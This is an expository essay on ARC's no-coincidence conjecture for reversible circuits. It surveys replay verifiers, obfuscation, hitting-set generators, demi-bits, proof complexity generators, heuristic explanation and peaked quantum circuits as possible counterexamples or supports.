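The list may be far longer than H − 8 bits, so counting circuits no longer works, but one can count functions instead. Whatever D is, a wrapper sends each input either to itself or to the same string with the last n bits flipped. Once the scramblers' keys are fixed, a circuit that V accepts has only two possible outputs on any given input. Let n = 16, give each scrambler a 128-bit key, and choose any six inputs. For one particular pair of keys, a random permutation of 48-bit strings gives one of the two possible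 outputs on each of the six inputs with probability about (2/2⁴⁸)⁶ = 2⁻²⁸². There are 2²⁵⁶ pairs of keys, so the probability that at least one pair fits is at most about 2⁻²⁶, or one in 67 million.

This calculation assumes that random circuits of this size are six-wise independent, which known theorems establish only for similar circuits when n is large. The calculation puts no limit on the size of D or the number of rewriting steps. If the keys grow in proportion to n, a fixed number of inputs is always enough.

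The rewriting path works as a certificate because the maker followed it to produce the circuit. Two equivalent circuits that nobody has connected in this way may have no short path between them. Canetti and colleagues point out that if every pair of equivalent circuits of the same size had a short path, that path would be a short witness of their equivalence, and NP would equal coNP. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) and *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) both state that deciding equivalence is as hard as any problem in coNP. So V can't assume that every P-circuit has a short path, but any circuit that somebody produced by local mixing in a reasonable number of steps does have one.

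Canetti and colleagues credit a more general version of their observation to Goldwasser and Rothblum, and the reasoning behind it also uses replay. A perfect obfuscator's outputs for two equivalent circuits would have exactly the same distribution, so some random choices for the first circuit and some for the second would produce the same output. Anyone who knows both sets of choices could rerun the obfuscator on each circuit and check that the outputs match, which would prove the circuits equivalent. If such an obfuscator existed for all circuits, equivalence would have short certificates and NP would equal coNP.

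### Obfuscation that comes with a proof of equivalence

Most obfuscators do not work by local rewriting, so they leave no path of rewrites. They may still come with a certificate. A scheme has perfect correctness if the obfuscated program always computes the original function, whatever the random choices. According to *On Succinct Obfuscation via Propositional Proofs* (Jain, Jin and colleagues, 2025), many such schemes have correctness proofs in PV, Stephen Cook's formal theory of reasoning with polynomial-time methods. Cook also showed how to translate a PV proof about inputs of every length into ordinary propositional proofs, one for each length, which a polynomial-time algorithm can write out. V could then replay the obfuscator and use the correctness proof to confirm that the function is unchanged, without needing an explanation of why the obfuscator hides anything.

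An obfuscator that Jain and Jin published in 2022 relies more on proofs of equivalence. Earlier obfuscators for programs that take inputs of varying length produced an output whose size grew with the longest input they allowed. Jain and Jin removed this dependence, but their guarantee that the obfuscations of two equivalent programs look alike holds only if PV can prove the programs equivalent.

Suppose a sceptic obfuscates a scrambled wrapper with this scheme and, to show that the wrapper is well hidden, names an equivalent program in which no wrapper is visible. The scheme's guarantee applies only if there is a PV proof that the two programs are equivalent. For each input length, that proof translates into a short certificate that they compute the same function, so V could have explained the second program too.

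Jain and colleagues note that, by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some equivalent programs have no PV proof of equivalence, and they report that the programs that security arguments need to compare often have no such proof. They get around this by adding other cryptographic tools, such as witness encryption, which encrypts a message under a mathematical statement so that anyone with a certificate for the statement can decrypt it. If the statement is false, nobody can decrypt the message efficiently.

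These tools can upgrade the restricted guarantee to a full one, but they are unproven in the required form. They all run into what cryptographers call the input-size barrier. A full guarantee covers any two equivalent programs, so a proof of security would, intuitively, have to run long enough to decide whether the programs are equivalent. Cryptographers therefore face a difficulty similar to the sceptic's, since they can most easily prove security for programs whose equivalence has a short proof.

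### Circuits that take too long to replay

To replay the maker's program, V needs enough time to run it. The conjecture allows V any polynomial running time, but the polynomial must be the same for all circuits. Suppose V runs for N² steps, where N is the length of the circuit's description. At n = 16 that is about 8.6 billion steps, or nine seconds at a billion steps a second. A maker who takes N³ steps needs about nine days. V can't rerun that computation, and a complete record of it would be too long to serve as advice. If V runs for N³ steps instead, the sceptic can choose a maker who takes N⁴. These makers are all efficient by the usual standards, but no single V has time to replay them all.

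A slow maker is still not enough for a refutation, because the advice can often let V skip the slow part. For example, the maker may be slow because it has to search. In the obfuscator of Canetti and colleagues, one component hides a single gate by generating random circuits that do nothing, stopping when one begins with that gate, and then deleting the gate. There are about 8m³ possible gates on m wires, so with 48 wires the maker might discard around 900,000 circuits before finding a suitable one. V doesn't need to repeat the search, since the advice records only the successful attempt.

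Another way is to make the random choices themselves hard to compute. The maker might apply a scrambling function to a password a trillion times and use the result as the key. The advice then contains the key, and replay works for every string r, however r was produced.

The slow work therefore has to affect the whole circuit, without producing a short intermediate result from which a fast program could finish the job. Local mixing might do this. The circuit does not grow during the kneading stage, so the maker can continue until the list of steps is longer than V can read.

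But a long history does not rule out a short path. A pack of cards shuffled for a year ends up in an order that at most 51 swaps could have produced, and local mixing may behave the same way. *Circuit complexity and functionality*, the paper that describes disconnected sectors of equivalent circuits, also argues, according to Canetti and colleagues, that random local changes thoroughly mix each sector in time polynomial in the circuit's size. If that is right, and if one polynomial bound holds for all the relevant sectors, then any two circuits in the same sector are at most polynomially many steps apart. V could then use the short path, however long the maker had kneaded. But the argument comes from statistical physics and is not a proof. Nobody has shown the opposite either, that long kneading produces circuits with no short path back to the start.

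### Generators that are slower than their tests

Complexity theorists have studied objects for which replay is too slow to serve as an explanation. These objects come from work on Arthur–Merlin protocols, in which Merlin tries to prove a claim to Arthur. Arthur, who has limited computing time, sends a random challenge. Merlin, who has no such limit, replies once, and Arthur checks the reply. Merlin can answer every challenge if the claim is true, but most challenges have no acceptable answer if it is false. AM is the class of properties that have such protocols.

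A well-known example is the property that two networks cannot be made identical by relabelling their points. Nobody knows a short certificate for this in general, but it has an Arthur–Merlin protocol.

One could turn such a protocol into an ordinary certificate by replacing the random challenge with a short fixed list of challenges. For every false claim of a given size, the list would need to contain at least one challenge that Merlin can't answer. Merlin's answers to the whole list would then be the certificate. Such a list is called a hitting set, and a procedure that produces one is a hitting-set generator.

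For a false claim, the challenges without an answer form a coNP set that contains most challenges. To refute the conjecture, the sceptic likewise needs a P-circuit in every coNP set that contains 99% of random circuits, so the P-circuits would have to be a hitting set for these sets.

Miltersen and Vinodchandran (1999), in *Derandomizing Arthur-Merlin games using hitting sets*, proved that every property in AM is in NP if a certain kind of hard problem exists. Both yes and no answers to the problem must have certificates checkable in exponential time. For some constant ε > 0, any circuit that solves it on inputs of length ℓ must also have size at least 2^(εℓ), even if the circuit receives free advice with each input.

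To build a generator from this kind of hardness, the maker applies a hard function f to inputs of only c log N bits, for some constant c. The maker can do this in time polynomial in N, with an exponent that depends on c. By assumption, a circuit with advice needs size about N^(εc) to compute f, and the maker chooses c large enough that this exceeds V's running time. The generator then outputs strings built from the values of f. If V accepted all of these strings but rejected most random ones, one could use V to build a circuit with advice that computes f and is smaller than the assumption allows.

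A cryptographic generator must run faster than the tests it defeats, because the user of a cipher wants encryption to be fast and attacks to be slow. A test that receives the seed can therefore rerun the generator. A hitting-set generator, by contrast, is slower than its tests. Its seed has only a few dozen bits for realistic N, so the advice could easily include it, but V cannot run the generator within its time limit.

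Such generators have uses in cryptography too. In a bit commitment, the sender fixes a bit without revealing it and cannot change it afterwards. In Moni Naor's standard scheme, the receiver first sends a random string of 3k bits. The sender can change the bit only if this string is the bitwise sum of two outputs of a pseudorandom generator with k-bit seeds. At most 2²ᵏ of the 2³ᵏ strings have this form. *Derandomization in Cryptography* (Barak, Ong and Vadhan, 2005) uses a hitting-set generator to build a commitment scheme in which the receiver sends nothing. The sender commits with every string in the hitting set, and at least one of them is not such a sum. A pair of seeds would explain a string that is such a sum, just as the maker's choices would explain a planted circuit. The hitting set is therefore guaranteed to contain a string with no explanation of this kind.

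If the hardness assumption is true, we can read a generator's outputs as descriptions of reversible circuits, and for any V that meets the 99% clause, at least one of these circuits has no advice that makes V accept. This holds for the universal replay verifier as well. A program and a short seed describe that circuit completely, but no advice works as an explanation for V. This is not a counterexample, because V only has to accept circuits with P, and nothing guarantees that the generator's outputs have P.

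Good generators tend not to produce circuits with P. Nearly all random circuits lack P, and a test with advice can confirm that a given circuit lacks it. If no such test can distinguish a generator's outputs from random circuits, nearly all of those outputs lack P too.

Feeding the generator's output into the planting procedure M as its random choices does not repair the argument. The resulting circuits have P, with rare exceptions, but M is fast, so V accepts M(r) for every r, including any r that took a long time to compute. The sceptic needs a slow procedure that makes only P-circuits and still hits every coNP set that contains 99% of random circuits. No such procedure is known, and the hardness assumptions used for AM do not appear to provide one.

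The more recent *Instance-Wise Hardness versus Randomness Tradeoffs for Arthur-Merlin Protocols* develops "targeted" hitting sets, which depend on the particular input to a protocol, and shows that the hardness they require is nearly equivalent to being able to remove the randomness. This is closer to the sceptic's situation, since the sceptic also knows which V has to fail. But these hitting sets also consist of challenges, which don't need any property of their own.

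The same hardness would also help the defender. If AM is contained in NP, V can use any Arthur–Merlin protocol by having the answers in its advice. Suppose D fires when its input is a relabelling that turns one network into another, and the maker has chosen two networks for which no relabelling exists. No short certificate that D never fires is known unconditionally, but if AM is contained in NP, one exists and V can check it.

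### Why short cryptographic proofs cannot stand in for replay

In cryptography, a succinct non-interactive argument is a short string that convinces a reader that a computation was done correctly. Checking it takes much less time than the computation did. If the advice contained a succinct argument that a slow program produced the circuit, V would not have to run the program.

This would satisfy the first condition of the conjecture, since an honest maker can always produce the argument. It fails the 99% clause because convincing arguments for false claims can exist. Cryptographers say "argument" instead of "proof" because the guarantee is only that no efficient cheater can find such an argument. Many constructions use a function that compresses the record of the computation to, say, 256 bits. Far more than 2²⁵⁶ records are possible, so many different records have the same compressed form,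 and the security depends on nobody being able to find two that do.

For ordinary purposes this is good enough, because a false argument that would take longer than the age of the universe to find does no harm. But the conjecture requires that for 99% of random circuits no advice exists that makes V accept. Suppose that arguments are 1,000 bits long and that each string has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing as an argument for a given false claim. Then, for a typical random circuit, the false claim "this slow program wrote this circuit" would have about 2⁸⁷² arguments that pass, so nearly every random circuit would have advice that makes V accept.

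The counting argument doesn't help V here, even if the advice is very short. In replay, each advice string determines one circuit, so a few strings can account for only a few circuits. With a succinct argument, V reads the circuit separately and checks whether the string fits it, and the same string may fit many circuits. Some succinct arguments have what Jain and colleagues call unique proofs, but this doesn't help either. It means only that an honest prover always produces the same string for a given claim, and other strings may still pass.

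V would need a proof system with short proofs of slow computations and no proofs of false claims. This is impossible in general if the computations may involve guessing a certificate. By the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem, a verifier with a larger time limit can check some properties that no verifier with a substantially smaller limit can, whatever advice it receives. Replay needs such proofs only for ordinary computations, because the maker's program involves no guessing once r is in the advice. Nobody has proved that short, perfectly sound proofs are impossible for all such computations, but nobody knows how to construct them either.

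## Facts with a reason but no short proof

V accepts a wrapper because of its layout, whether or not D ever fires. A sceptic may object that this explains nothing, because a real explanation would show that the circuit has P. Defenders of the conjecture ask only that an explanation make P unsurprising. The difference between these standards is clear in a plain wrapper that hides nothing.

### A string without a seed

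Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 2n, and let t be a string of 2n random bits. The test D reads an n-bit seed and accepts if G maps that seed to t. Its other n input wires can serve as scratch wires. The wrapper around D has property P exactly when G maps no seed to t.

Almost every string t has no seed. G maps each of its 2ⁿ seeds to one string, so it can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. At n = 16, there are 65,536 seeds and about 4.3 billion strings, so a random t has a seed with probability at most one in 65,536. At n = 128, the probability is below one in 10³⁸.

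Showing that one particular t has no seed is harder. A seed would prove that t has one, but the obvious proof that t has none is a list of all 2ⁿ seeds with their outputs, which nobody could write down at n = 128.

A badly designed generator can allow short proofs that t has no seed. If G wrote its seed twice, it would be enough to point out that the two halves of t differ. Short proofs also exist whenever each output bit of G is the sum, modulo 2, of some of the seed bits. By linear algebra, if t has no seed, there is a set of positions whose bits add up to an even number in every output of G and to an odd number in t, so naming those positions is a short proof. But these proofs also give efficient tests that distinguish G's outputs from random strings, so a secure generator doesn't allow them. It might still allow short proofs that are hard to find.

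### Demi-bits

In 1997 Steven Rudich proposed a kind of generator that would rule out nearly all such proofs. A circuit that reads a string together with some advice accepts the string if at least one choice of advice makes it output 1. The outputs of a generator G are *demi-bits* if every circuit of moderate size that accepts a noticeable fraction of all strings also accepts some output of G.

*Failure of the strong feasible disjunction property* (Krajíček, 2026) gives the exact version. The demi-hardness of G is the smallest s for which some circuit of size s accepts at least a 1/s fraction of all strings but no output of G. Rudich conjectured that some generator that adds a single bit to its seed has demi-hardness 2^(n^ε) for a constant ε > 0. He also suggested a candidate based on the subset-sum problem, which asks for numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

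The definition has to be one-sided, because if a string is an output of G, its seed, given as advice, always proves it. Rudich conjectured that advice can't prove that a string is not an output of G, except for a tiny fraction of strings.

A proof checker is a circuit of the kind Rudich considered, with the proof as its advice. It never accepts an output of G, because the statement "this string has no seed" is false for those outputs. So if G's outputs are demi-bits, nearly all strings t have no seed and no short proof of this in any proof system. A verifier that accepted only P-circuits would reject nearly all of our wrappers.

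This is much stronger than NP ≠ coNP, which gives some P-circuits without certificates. Those circuits could be rare and hard to construct. With demi-bits, anybody can make one by tossing a coin 2n times, with almost no risk of failure.

There is little evidence for the assumption. In 2024, Tzameret and Zhang showed how to get more than one extra demi-bit from an n-bit seed, but only up to n + n^c bits in total, for a constant c < 1. Our G doubles its seed, so we have to assume directly that its outputs are demi-bits. Krajíček is also wary of Rudich's original conjecture. Because researchers know "essentially nothing" about the power of large unrestricted circuits, he prefers to call such hypotheses consistent with present knowledge rather than plausible.

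### Proof complexity generators

Since the early 2000s, Krajíček, Alexander Razborov and others have studied the same kind of statement in logic. A propositional proof system is a polynomial-time program that turns strings, called proofs, into formulas. It produces exactly the formulas that are true under all settings of their variables. The statement "b has no seed" translates into such a formula, of size polynomial in the length of b.

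A proof complexity generator G is hard for a proof system if, for every polynomial bound on proof length, the system can prove that b is outside G's range for only finitely many strings b. Demi-bits, by contrast, allow short proofs for a small fraction of strings. Krajíček and others conjecture that some single generator is hard for all proof systems.

A favourite example takes the description of a small circuit as its seed and outputs the circuit's truth table, the list of its answers on all inputs. Here "b has no seed" means that no circuit of the chosen size computes the function b. A circuit with 20 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates takes about 24,000 bits to describe, while its truth table has 1,048,576 bits, so almost no function on 20 bits has a circuit that small. But complexity theorists still can't prove that any particular function defined by a problem in NP needs large circuits.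 The best known proofs show only that the number of gates must be several times the number of inputs.

Two papers from 2025 derive proof complexity generators from demi-bits. Krajíček presents a simple form of one construction, due to Rahul Ilango:

1. Start with a G that adds slightly more than log n bits to its seed and whose outputs are demi-bits. For nearly all strings a, there is no short proof that a has no seed.
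2. Fix n random strings s₁, …, sₙ, called shifts. The new generator takes a seed u and a number j, and outputs the bitwise sum of G(u) and sⱼ.
3. Suppose some string b had a short proof that it is not an output of the new generator. Then for every j, the sum of b and sⱼ would have a short proof that it is not an output of G.
4. For any one b, it is very unlikely that all n of these sums are among the few strings with short proofs. It is so unlikely that, with high probability, it happens for no b at all.

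The shifts therefore turn hardness for most strings into hardness for all strings. They also make the new generator depend on fixed random strings that no known uniform procedure produces.

The other paper, *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits* (Ren, Wang and Zhong, 2025), studies range avoidance, the task of producing a string that a given G cannot output. For our G, a random string almost always works. But the paper shows that if demi-bits exist, the task is hard even for nondeterministic algorithms, which may guess. Under stronger assumptions about particular generators, it is hard even when each output bit is a constant-degree polynomial in the seed bits. Linear algebra gives short proofs when the degree is one, so a modest increase in degree may be enough to lose them.

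*Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) shows that discarding output bits also works. If a generator stretches its seed more than tenfold, a random subset of its output bits forms a proof complexity generator with constant probability. G has at most 2ⁿ outputs, and for each of them the statement that it has no seed is false and so has no proof. A variant of the result requires only that the number of statements of this form without short proofs be slightly larger than 2ⁿ.

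Krajíček's theorem assumes the demi-bit conjecture and that some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits can query an NP oracle. Under these assumptions, every sufficiently strong proof system has short proofs that at least one string on a certain list lacks a seed, but no short proof that any particular string on the list lacks one.

### The short reason

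None of these results affects the reason t has no seed, which is that 2ⁿ seeds can't cover 2²ⁿ strings. This argument takes one line and assumes nothing about G. It proves that nearly all strings lack a seed, but not that t does. If the maker had secretly run G on a seed and used the output as t, the same argument would apply even though t would have a seed.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of reasoning defeasible, and illustrate it with primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, we expect infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, which most mathematicians believe. By the same argument, we would expect infinitely many pairs that differ by 1, until we notice that one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

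A proof verifier returns "true", "false" or "don't know", and a single valid proof settles the matter. A *heuristic estimator* takes a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, which a later argument may overturn. For our wrapper, a good estimator would initially put the chance that t has a seed at no more than 2⁻ⁿ, then revise that estimate if given a seed.

ARC's V resembles a proof verifier, except that it may accept some circuits that lack P. If G's outputs are demi-bits, then by definition no V can accept every wrapper whose t lacks a seed and reject every wrapper whose t has one. Any V that satisfies the conjecture must then accept some wrappers that lack P.

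V can also check more than the layout. It could require D to compare some circuit's output with a fixed string that has many more bits than the seed. That would exclude a wrapper whose D accepts half its inputs, and would leave only wrappers for which the counting argument makes P likely. Neyman expects V to need stricter checks of this sort if the 99% in the conjecture moves closer to 100%, since V can then flag fewer circuits. The family of wrappers would survive those checks at any figure below 100%.

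### Two kinds of absence

P is also the absence of something, but the one-line reason doesn't explain it, because the two cases differ in how many inputs could hit the target. The table below treats each function as random and gives the probability that it misses one particular output string.

| Function (n = 16) | Inputs | Average number of hits | Chance of no hit | Bits of luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
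| 16 bits to 32 | 65,536 | 1/65,536 | 99.998% | 0.00002 |
| 16 bits to 16 | 65,536 | 1 | 37% | 1.4 |
| 32 bits to 16 | 4.3 billion | 65,536 | e^(−65,536) | 94,500 |

A function that stretches its input misses most strings, so it is no surprise if it misses t. A function that compresses 32 bits to 16 normally reaches every string thousands of times, so if it never outputs sixteen zeros, something must be preventing it. ARC used this property before it moved to reversible circuits. In the middle case, such as whether SHA-256 ever outputs all zeros, neither answer would call for an explanation.

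Seen as a permutation of 48-bit strings, our wrapper belongs with the compressing function, because 2³² inputs all avoid endings that a random circuit would hit about 65,536 times. Explaining the layout reduces the 94,500 bits of luck to 0.00002 bits, because P then depends only on whether t has a seed, but it doesn't settle whether t has one.

ARC calls its method for this kind of bookkeeping surprise accounting. It adds the number of bits an explanation uses to the surprise that remains once one accepts the explanation. Hilton discusses a small circuit that outputs TRUE on all 256 of its inputs, for which the best explanation found uses 23 bits. He concedes that the totals depend on a somewhat arbitrary choice of which circuits to count as the alternatives, and that ARC has not resolved this. For P, ARC specifies the distribution of random circuits, so the alternatives are at least fixed.

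The working notes *refuting NCP* consider random logical formulas as a possible counterexample. The formulas are made of clauses, and each clause rules out one of the eight settings of three variables. With 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, a given assignment satisfies the whole formula with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. There are only about 10³⁰ assignments, so nearly every such formula is unsatisfiable. This count gives a reason to expect that a particular formula is unsatisfiable, but according to the notes, a proof usually has to be exponentially long, at least in the proof systems for which the question has been settled. The notes list the example among those that "don't count", because the property has to be one that a heuristic argument makes very unlikely, and most dense random formulas are unsatisfiable.

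### Gödel, Wolfram and the counting of coincidences

A reader's comment under ARC's post argued that the general principle and ARC's formal version of it are both almost certainly false. Some mathematical patterns hold for a very long time before they break. For example, the number of primes below x is less than a standard estimate for every x checked so far, but exceeds it somewhere before 10³¹⁷. Gödel's speed-up theorem also shows that some statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given system but short proofs in a stronger one. The reader thought it would be an enormous coincidence if these two phenomena never occurred together.

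Hilton replied that a reason need not be a proof. His example was Chebyshev's bias: primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. Up to 100, there are 13 of the first kind and 11 of the second. Mathematicians understand heuristically why this happens, but their proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody has proved. Hilton also used the mathematician John Conway's word "probvious" for statements with a convincing heuristic argument and perhaps no proof.

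The standard illustration of Gödel's theorem supports Hilton. It uses a statement such as "This statement has no proof in S shorter than a trillion symbols," where S is some formal system. If the statement had a proof that short, it would be false, and S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, the statement is true, and its shortest proof in S is at least a trillion symbols long. This short argument is a good reason to believe the statement.

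A theorem of Gregory Chaitin goes further, to facts with no proof of any length. Monroe (2025), in *A Proposed Characterization of p-Simulation Between Theories*, calls a string random if no program of at most half its length outputs it. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ programs of at most 500 bits, so a string of 1,000 coin tosses fails to be random with probability below 2⁻⁴⁹⁹. This is the same counting argument as for t, with a universal computer in place of G, and it shows that nearly all long strings are random. Yet Chaitin proved that for any sound theory whose theorems a computer can list, there is a length beyond which the theory can't prove any string random. Unlike the results on demi-bits, his theorem needs no unproven hypothesis, but it doesn't carry over to circuits because the programs have no time limit.

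The reader was not persuaded that heuristics would save the conjecture, and turned to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. Wolfram holds that the only way to find out what many simple systems do is to run them. On this view, most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. The reader accepted that the digits of π were a different case, but thought mathematicians rely on taste to tell such "nice" objects from arbitrary ones, and that no formal criterion could replace that taste.

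Hilton answered with a counting argument. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify a computation, and a certain outcome should occur 1% of the time. There are 1,024 such computations, so about ten should have that outcome by chance, and none of the ten needs a reason. A coincidence needs a reason only if its improbability, measured in bits, far exceeds the number of bits used to specify the computation. ARC chose P to meet this standard, which it does by a wide margin once n is a little above 16.

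The count also covers the reader's example, a cellular automaton with a 15,000-bit description that has not stopped after 15,000 steps. Programs that have run for a long time commonly never stop, so there is no coincidence to explain, even if the only way to learn anything about the automaton is to run it. Gowers also has a "no-miracles" principle. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) distinguishes it from the no-coincidence principle by whether the fact is unexpected on probabilistic grounds. The reader's appeal to taste fits better with the no-miracles principle, which ARC did not try to formalise.

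The reader's last argument was that any heuristic system must have its own Gödel statement, which will then look like a coincidence. Nobody in the exchange constructed one. The natural attempt, which does not come from a published source, is a wrapper C whose test D fires when its input is advice that makes V accept C. If no advice works, D never fires, so C has P and V has missed a P-circuit. If some advice works, D fires, and V has accepted a circuit that lacks P. A V that satisfies the conjecture would accept C, which is one of the many mistakes the conjecture allows. The construction fails anyway, because D would have to simulate V reading all of C, which takes more gates than C has. If C could contain such a D, the argument would prove that NP differs from coNP.

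Gödel's theorems also lose force when scaled down to finite statements. A theory cannot prove its own consistency, but it may still have efficient proofs that it contains no contradiction of at most n symbols. Monroe reports that Pavel Pudlák showed this for a broad range of theories. Some stronger theory's statements of this kind must be hard to prove, but only if there is no optimal proof system, one whose proofs are never much longer than those of any other system. Researchers widely believe that no such system exists, but they haven't proved it.

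The reader is probably right that simple true facts can lack short proofs, and the work on demi-bits supports this more sharply than Gödel's theorem does. This would refute a version of the conjecture that required every explanation to be a proof. It does not refute ARC's version, because in each of these examples the fact is either unsurprising or has a short reason. Hilton's count also leaves a gap. It shows that P-circuits are too rare to arise by luck, but there might still be no polynomial-length description of what produces them that V can check.

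## Circuits that have the property though nobody planted it

Replay explains a circuit by rerunning the procedure that made it. But the conjecture covers every P-circuit, including those that no efficient procedure would produce. A sceptic can therefore consider a circuit picked at random from all the reversible circuits of some size that have P. Nobody has hidden anything in this circuit, so the sceptic can ask why it should have a short explanation.

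A reader asked the Alignment Research Center (ARC) this question about circuits of depth n in the comments under its post. ARC replied that it had experimented with small reversible circuits drawn in this way, and that their structure was so obvious that anyone looking at one could see at once that P held. ARC had no experiments on large circuits, and relied instead on Gowers's intuition that something so improbable must have a reason. ARC did not give the sizes of the circuits or say how many it had examined.

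### What a random draw picks out

ARC saw structure in small P-circuits, which at first seems not to fit the arithmetic. At ARC's depth of n² layers, chance alone should produce P-circuits up to n = 15. With only n layers, as in the reader's question, there are fewer circuits, and chance should produce P-circuits only up to n = 10. Small circuits are therefore the ones where P can hold for no reason.

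Among circuits with P, those that have it for a simple reason probably greatly outnumber those that don't. The following estimate is not a published result. Suppose a bit starts on one of the last n wires, and every gate it enters sends it to one of the gate's three output wires, either unchanged or flipped, regardless of the other two bits. If the bit ends up flipped on one of the last n wires, the circuit has P, because any input ending in n zeros gives an output with a 1 somewhere in the last n places.

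Of the 40,320 possible gates, 3,456 (3 in 35) pass a given input bit along like this. The bit comes out flipped half the time, and it finishes on one of the last n wires about a third of the time. So a random circuit with L layers carries a given bit in the required way with probability of about (3/35)ᴸ ÷ 6, which is 3.54 × L + 2.6 bits when written as a negative base-2 logarithm. For n = 1 and L = 1, the probability is 1 in 70, exactly the share of gates that have P. The table compares the number of bits with the corresponding figure for getting P by pure chance.

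| n | Bits for P by pure chance | Bits for a carried bit, n layers | Bits for a carried bit, n² layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 13 | 34 |
| 4 | 23 | 17 | 59 |
| 6 | 92 | 24 | 130 |
| 7 | 185 | 27 | 176 |
| 10 | 1,477 | 38 | 357 |
| 16 | 94,500 | 59 | 910 |

More circuits have P because they carry a bit than by chance from n = 4 onward for circuits with n layers, and from n = 7 onward for circuits with n² layers. With n = 8 and eight layers, about 2⁹⁵⁰ circuits should have P by chance, but about 2¹²⁹⁰ have it because they carry a bit. A random draw would practically never find a circuit that has P by chance. Plain sampling is practical only up to about n = 8, where one circuit in a few hundred million carries a suitable bit, and the odds worsen about tenfold each time n increases by one.

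We would therefore expect ARC's result whether the conjecture is true or false. It shows that simple reasons are common among small P-circuits, as expected from the count, but it is little evidence about whether any P-circuit lacks a reason.

For large n, the same count limits which features a random P-circuit is likely to have. At n = 16 and ARC's depth, at least one random circuit in 2⁹¹⁰ has P. If fewer than one random circuit in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has some feature, then less than one P-circuit in 2⁹⁰ has it, even if every circuit with the feature has P, so a random P-circuit would almost certainly lack it. Cancellation is one such feature. A circuit can have P because it flips every bit and the rest of its gates undo one another, but then about half of its gates are determined by the other half, and only about one random circuit in 2⁴⁶⁰⁰⁰ is like this. Planted circuits are far rarer, at about one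 in 2⁹²⁶⁰⁰ for a maker with a 128-bit seed.

So a random P-circuit very probably has P for some reason that requires at most about 910 bits. A carried bit is one such reason, and V can find it without any advice by following each of the last n wires through the circuit. The count does not rule out a more obscure reason that requires fewer bits and is even more common. If there is one, a random P-circuit will usually have P for that reason instead.

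The conjecture also requires an explanation for the P-circuits that random sampling never finds. One could imagine discarding every P-circuit that carries a bit, sampling from the rest, discarding those with whatever structure shows up next, and so on. Each round would reveal the most likely remaining reason for a circuit to have P. The sceptic believes that at some point the remaining circuits have nothing in common that V can check. Sampling can't settle this, because after the first few rounds nobody could find another P-circuit to examine.

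ARC did prove a principle of this kind in a simpler setting, and it holds for every object, not just typical ones. Take three groups of n points and link each pair of points from different groups with a probability of about 1/√n. The network then has about n^1.5 triangles, with a standard deviation of about n^0.75. For any fixed ε > 0, a network with more than about n^(1.75+ε) triangles is so improbable that none should exist by chance. ARC found a verifier that accepts every such network, given advice whose length is at most a constant times the number of links, and accepts almost no random network. ARC had to restrict the verifier to linear time, because a verifier allowed any polynomial amount of time could count the triangles. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to other polygons and to permanents, which are sums over a matrix's entries that are very hard to compute. ARC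 concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to be interesting, and moved on to circuits. The theorem shows that an unplanted coincidence can be guaranteed to have an explanation, but only in settings where a coincidence has few ways to arise.

### The quantum version of the question

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, has asked a similar question about quantum computers. A quantum circuit on n qubits starts from a string of n zeros, and measuring the qubits at the end gives a random string of n bits. If the circuit is chosen at random, each of the 2ⁿ strings has a tiny probability. A circuit is δ-peaked if some string comes out with probability at least δ.

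In *Circuit Conspiracies*, an April 2024 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, Aaronson (2024) compared two problems. The first is whether an ordinary computer can easily tell most quantum circuits of a given size with strongly peaked outputs from random circuits. The second, from Paul Christiano, then at ARC, is the same question for neural networks whose outputs avoid a particular string, except that the computer may also have advice. Both problems concern most circuits or networks, so they correspond to the random draw. ARC's conjecture is stricter because it covers all of them.

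A peak is also easier to certify than P, because the peaked string is itself the certificate. Anyone with a quantum computer can check it by running the circuit a few times. P is the claim that something never happens, so no single string can certify it. *Heuristic Quantum Advantage with Peaked Circuits* (Gharibyan, Mullath and colleagues, 2025) makes the first point precise by proving that, if neither the input nor the output string is known, deciding whether a circuit has a peak is complete for QCMA, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have ordinary certificates that a quantum computer can check. It remains open what a classical computer can learn from the circuit's description.

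Physicists care about this because a peaked circuit would make a good test of a quantum computer. The examiner already knows the string that the machine has to find. In today's best-known demonstrations, the machine instead samples from a random circuit, and an ordinary computer needs exponential time to check the samples.

Aaronson and Zhang (2024), in *On verifiable quantum advantage with peaked circuit sampling*, first consider generating random circuits and keeping those that happen to be peaked. They give two conflicting intuitions about the circuits that remain. Most may be peaked for trivial reasons, such as long runs of gates followed by their inverses. Or most may move the state through the space of quantum states as any random circuit does and happen to end near a single string. The split-circuit assumption of Canetti and colleagues rests on something like the second intuition,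 for ordinary reversible circuits that compute a fixed function.

Aaronson and Zhang could not test random draws directly because large peaks are too rare. They prove that for typical kinds of random circuit on n qubits, the probability of a peak of size δ is at most about 1/(δ² × 2ⁿ). In 10,000 random circuits with ten qubits and ten layers, the largest peak they found was below 0.04. So they studied circuits with random layers followed by a smaller number of "peaking" layers. They chose the gates in the peaking layers by gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, to make the probability of one string as large as possible.

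With as many peaking layers as random ones the task is trivial, since the peaking layers can undo the random ones. Aaronson and Zhang tested how large a peak fewer layers could produce. With 12 qubits and 40 random layers, ten peaking layers gave an average peak of about 0.2. The probabilities of the other strings looked just like those of a random circuit, and the size of the peak varied little between circuits. The peaking layers did more than undo the last few random layers, because the average peak was nearly the cube root of what undoing those layers alone would have given, which is a large increase for a small probability.

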